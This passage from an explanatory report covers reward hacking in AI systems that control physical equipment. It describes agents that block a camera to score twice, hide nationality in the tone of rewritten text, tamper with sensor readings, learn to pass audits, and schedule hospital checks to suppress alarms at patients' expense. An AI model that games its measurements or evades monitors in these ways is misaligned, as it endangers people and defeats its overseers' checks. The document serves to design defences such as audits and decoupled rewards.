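The experiments are less informative about human supervisors. The ratings came from a program trained on the true rewards, and each result is an average of only two training runs. The agents trained for roughly 100 million steps, far more than people could rate. A human supervisor would have to judge actions without seeing their results.

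### Later work on approval

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) develops the short-sighted part of this approach. Its agent learns only from the reward for its next step, plus an overseer's approval for steps that seem useful later, so it gains nothing by setting up a trick that would earn reward several steps ahead. In one test, an agent had to push a box into a hole, and a camera ended the episode when it detected a box there. An agent trained the ordinary way learned to block the camera and score twice, but one trained with MONA did not.

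The overseer has to judge whether a plan looks good without using its actual results. In one test, an agent rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality. When the researchers based approval on a frozen model's decisions on the rewritten text, the agent learned to convey nationality through the text's tone.

Under MONA, the tank AI would still gain from rinsing, because a rinse raises its reward within one step. MONA may also prevent an agent from learning good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025 and preferred better monitoring instead.

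*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026), a follow-up study, shows how much depends on the overseer. In the published camera-task results that Heath used, ordinary training led to cheating in 91.5% of episodes, while MONA with perfect approval led to none. Heath then replaced the perfect approval with a learned model's estimates. In the best run, the agent never cheated, but it did the task as intended in only 11.9% of episodes, compared with 99.9% under perfect approval. The runs with learned approval lasted at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, so the agent may have learned too little to cheat.

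A different approach is to screen experiences before the agent learns from them. The method that Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, propose works in three steps:

1. When a reward differs from what the agent expected, the program simulates further training with and without that experience.
2. It uses the agent's current estimate of value to compare the two resulting policies.
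3. It discards the experience if learning from it would lower the estimated value.

In seven simulated tasks, including two in which a robot could earn a bonus by triggering a sensor malfunction, the method performed about as well as training on the true reward. It needs extra computation and a starting set of experiences that contain no cheating. For the tank, engineers could collect these with the rinse disabled.

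### How many readings an audit needs

An audit compares the feed with an independent reading. At the plant, a technician could measure the tank with a portable thermometer at times the AI cannot predict. Let *d* be the average shading the plant wants to detect, and *s* the standard deviation of the differences between paired readings. For a 5% chance of flagging an honest system and an 80% chance of detecting real shading, the technician needs about

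*n* = (1.960 + 0.842)² × *s*² / *d*² ≈ 7.85 × *s*² / *d*²

pairs. If *s* is 10 and *d* is 2, that is 7.85 × 100 / 4, or about 196. Detecting an average shading of 1 takes four times as many, 785. The pairs should be spread over time, because readings taken seconds apart share many of the same errors and add little information.

The AI may shade only some readings. If it shades one in five by 10, the average shading is still 2, but the differences within pairs vary more, so the audit needs about 228 random pairs. If the shading occurs only when the tank is close to its limit, about ten pairs taken at those times are enough. Britain's limits on wind forecast errors, by contrast, leave out the half-hours that matter most.

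Two accurate thermometers can also differ by 2 degrees because they are in different places. To rule this out, the technician can compare the gap between them before and after the AI starts being rewarded on the reading. This requires 392 pairs of readings in each period, or 784 in total.

If each monthly audit has a 5% chance of flagging an honest system, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 46% (1 − 0.95¹²), so the plant should repeat a failed audit before it blames the AI. The results must also stay out of the reward, or the AI may learn to pass the audit, as Uesato and colleagues' agent learned to get past the detector. The researchers suggest using a detector to decide whether to deploy a system. Even this creates some pressure to fool it if engineers keep retraining the AI until it passes.

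### Rewarding the physical result

The chemical plant could base the AI's reward on a laboratory test of the product, so that it rewards a physical result, as Australia's frequency payments do. Overheating spoils the product, and rinsing the thermometer does not change the test result.

But the result arrives hours later, which makes it harder for the AI to learn which action caused it. The tank might also become dangerous before the product suffers. Serious accidents are too rare to train on. If one batch in 10,000 overheats dangerously, the AI may run for years without an example.

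This approach is compatible with Farquhar and colleagues' warning about outcomes because they apply to different situations. Rewarding outcomes works when the AI cannot influence how they are measured and people understand how it could achieve them. MONA is meant for an AI whose strategies people may not understand.

The table compares the protections against three ways in which the tank's AI could cheat. It assumes that an alarm does not stop production.

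| Protection | Overwriting the stored reading | Rinsing the thermometer | Overheating a spot with no thermometer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate alarm thermometer | Alarm still works | Alarm still works if the rinse cannot reach it | No protection |
| One-way link | Blocked | No protection | No protection |
| No temperature in the reward, by rule or design | No gain | No gain | No protection |
| Decoupled approval | No gain if it changes all ratings equally | Depends on the supervisor | Depends on the supervisor |
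| Random audit | Detected afterwards | Detected afterwards | Missed unless the technician measures there |
| Reward for product quality | No gain | No gain | Lower reward if the product spoils |

A separate alarm thermometer, a one-way link and audits at varying spots in the tank would together cover all three, although the audits would find a hot spot only after it had formed.

### Official guidance in 2025 and 2026

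The fullest official advice is in CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency wrote with eight other agencies, including those of Australia, Germany and the United Kingdom. *Operational technology* means computer systems that monitor or control physical equipment. The main recommendations that bear on shared feeds are:

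- Plants should send data out to an AI without giving it lasting access to the control network, and use one-way transfer when data go to business networks.
- Where an AI changes the control logic, operators should use safety thresholds, alternative sensors or other triggers that bring in a person.
- Operators should be able to return to conventional automation or manual control.
- Large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

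The document's advice on alternative sensors comes closest to requiring an independent reading, but all of its guidance is voluntary. It has no rule on whether a reading that triggers an alarm may also be used to calculate an AI's reward. The one-way transfers are meant to keep intruders out of the plant's network, and would not stop an AI from rinsing a thermometer to change its reading.

In an example from the document, a fictional company wants an AI to predict generator failures, with the aim of cutting downtime by 25%, and requires false alarms to be rare. These goals are sensible for the company, but an engineer who turned them into a training reward would give the AI a reason to warn less often.

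Newer documents may eventually fill this gap. In *Concept Note*, Sheh and Stanley (2026) of NIST, the US standards institute, outline a planned profile for trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure, including industrial control systems. The note sets no requirements. In May 2026, CISA and partner agencies announced guidance on the careful adoption of agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks on their own (CISA, 2026).

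*Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, a 2026 essay in Issues in Science and Technology, proposes that every major evaluation method should expire unless independent reviewers confirm that it still works. The same rule would suit a shared feed. The plant would have to repeat its audit every year or stop using the reading in the reward. The essay also cites a March 2026 NIST report, which found that monitoring AI systems after release is much less developed than testing them before release.

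### An AI that schedules checks on a hospital ward

Suppose a hospital ward wants fewer false alarms. It has 30 patients, and its nurses can make 180 checks a day. An AI schedules each patient's checks, and its reward rises as the number of alarms falls. Twenty-five patients are stable and set off a false alarm at 4% of checks. The other five are unwell and set off a genuine alarm at 40% of checks.

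| Unwell patients checked | Checks on stable patients per day | Alarms per day | Average delay before a check can detect a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every 2 hours | 120 | 28.8 | 1 hour |
| Every 4 hours | 150 | 18 | 2 hours |
| Every 8 hours | 165 | 12.6 | 4 hours |

The AI earns the most from the last of these schedules, which leaves the sickest patients unchecked for the longest. Every recorded reading is accurate, and the nurses make 180 checks under each schedule, so a manager who looked only at accuracy and the number of checks would notice nothing wrong.

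The hospital could redesign the system in several steps:

1. Clinicians set a minimum number of checks for each patient, based on the latest early warning score. The AI can choose the exact times and add checks but cannot remove any.
2. Alarms go directly to nurses, and the AI receives a copy through a one-way link. It cannot silence an alarm or change its limits.
3. The number of alarms no longer affects the reward. The AI earns points for schedules that wake patients less often at night and spare nurses unnecessary walking.
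4. Each morning the AI independently draws up two schedules. The ward uses one, and a senior nurse rates the other.

Applying the diagram test to step 3 reveals a remaining problem. When an alarm sounds, a nurse walks to the patient, and a high score leads to more checks and waking. The AI would therefore still gain by timing checks for moments when a patient is likely to look well. To remove this incentive, the hospital should exclude from the reward any walking or waking that results from an alarm or a high score.

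Step 4 lets the nurse judge things that are hard to put into a formula, such as whether a schedule suits a confused patient. But one ward produces only 365 ratings a year, so the hospital would need to combine ratings from many wards or train the AI mostly in simulation.

For an audit, a separate program could pick five random patients and times each day. A nurse would measure each patient and compare the result with the last recorded early warning score. If the AI leaves patients unchecked as they get worse, audit scores will exceed recorded scores by a wider margin than before the AI started. Suppose the differences have a standard deviation of 1.5 points and the hospital wants to detect an increase of 0.5 points in the average difference. It would need about 142 audit checks before the AI starts and 142 afterwards, with each set taking just over four weeks. Five audit checks a day would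 add less than 3% to the 180 checks nurses already do.

If the gap grows, the hospital can go back to checking everyone every four hours, in line with CISA's advice to keep a fallback that does not depend on AI. It should also investigate every cardiac arrest. But a ward that has two arrests one year could have four the next by chance, so they are too rare to serve as the reward.

The redesigned ward will probably have more alarms than under the original reward. If clinicians require a check on unwell patients every four hours, the table gives at least 18 alarms a day instead of 12.6. Managers who wanted a quieter ward may then prefer a vendor whose AI produces fewer alarms, which would again give vendors a reason to train their systems to avoid alarms.
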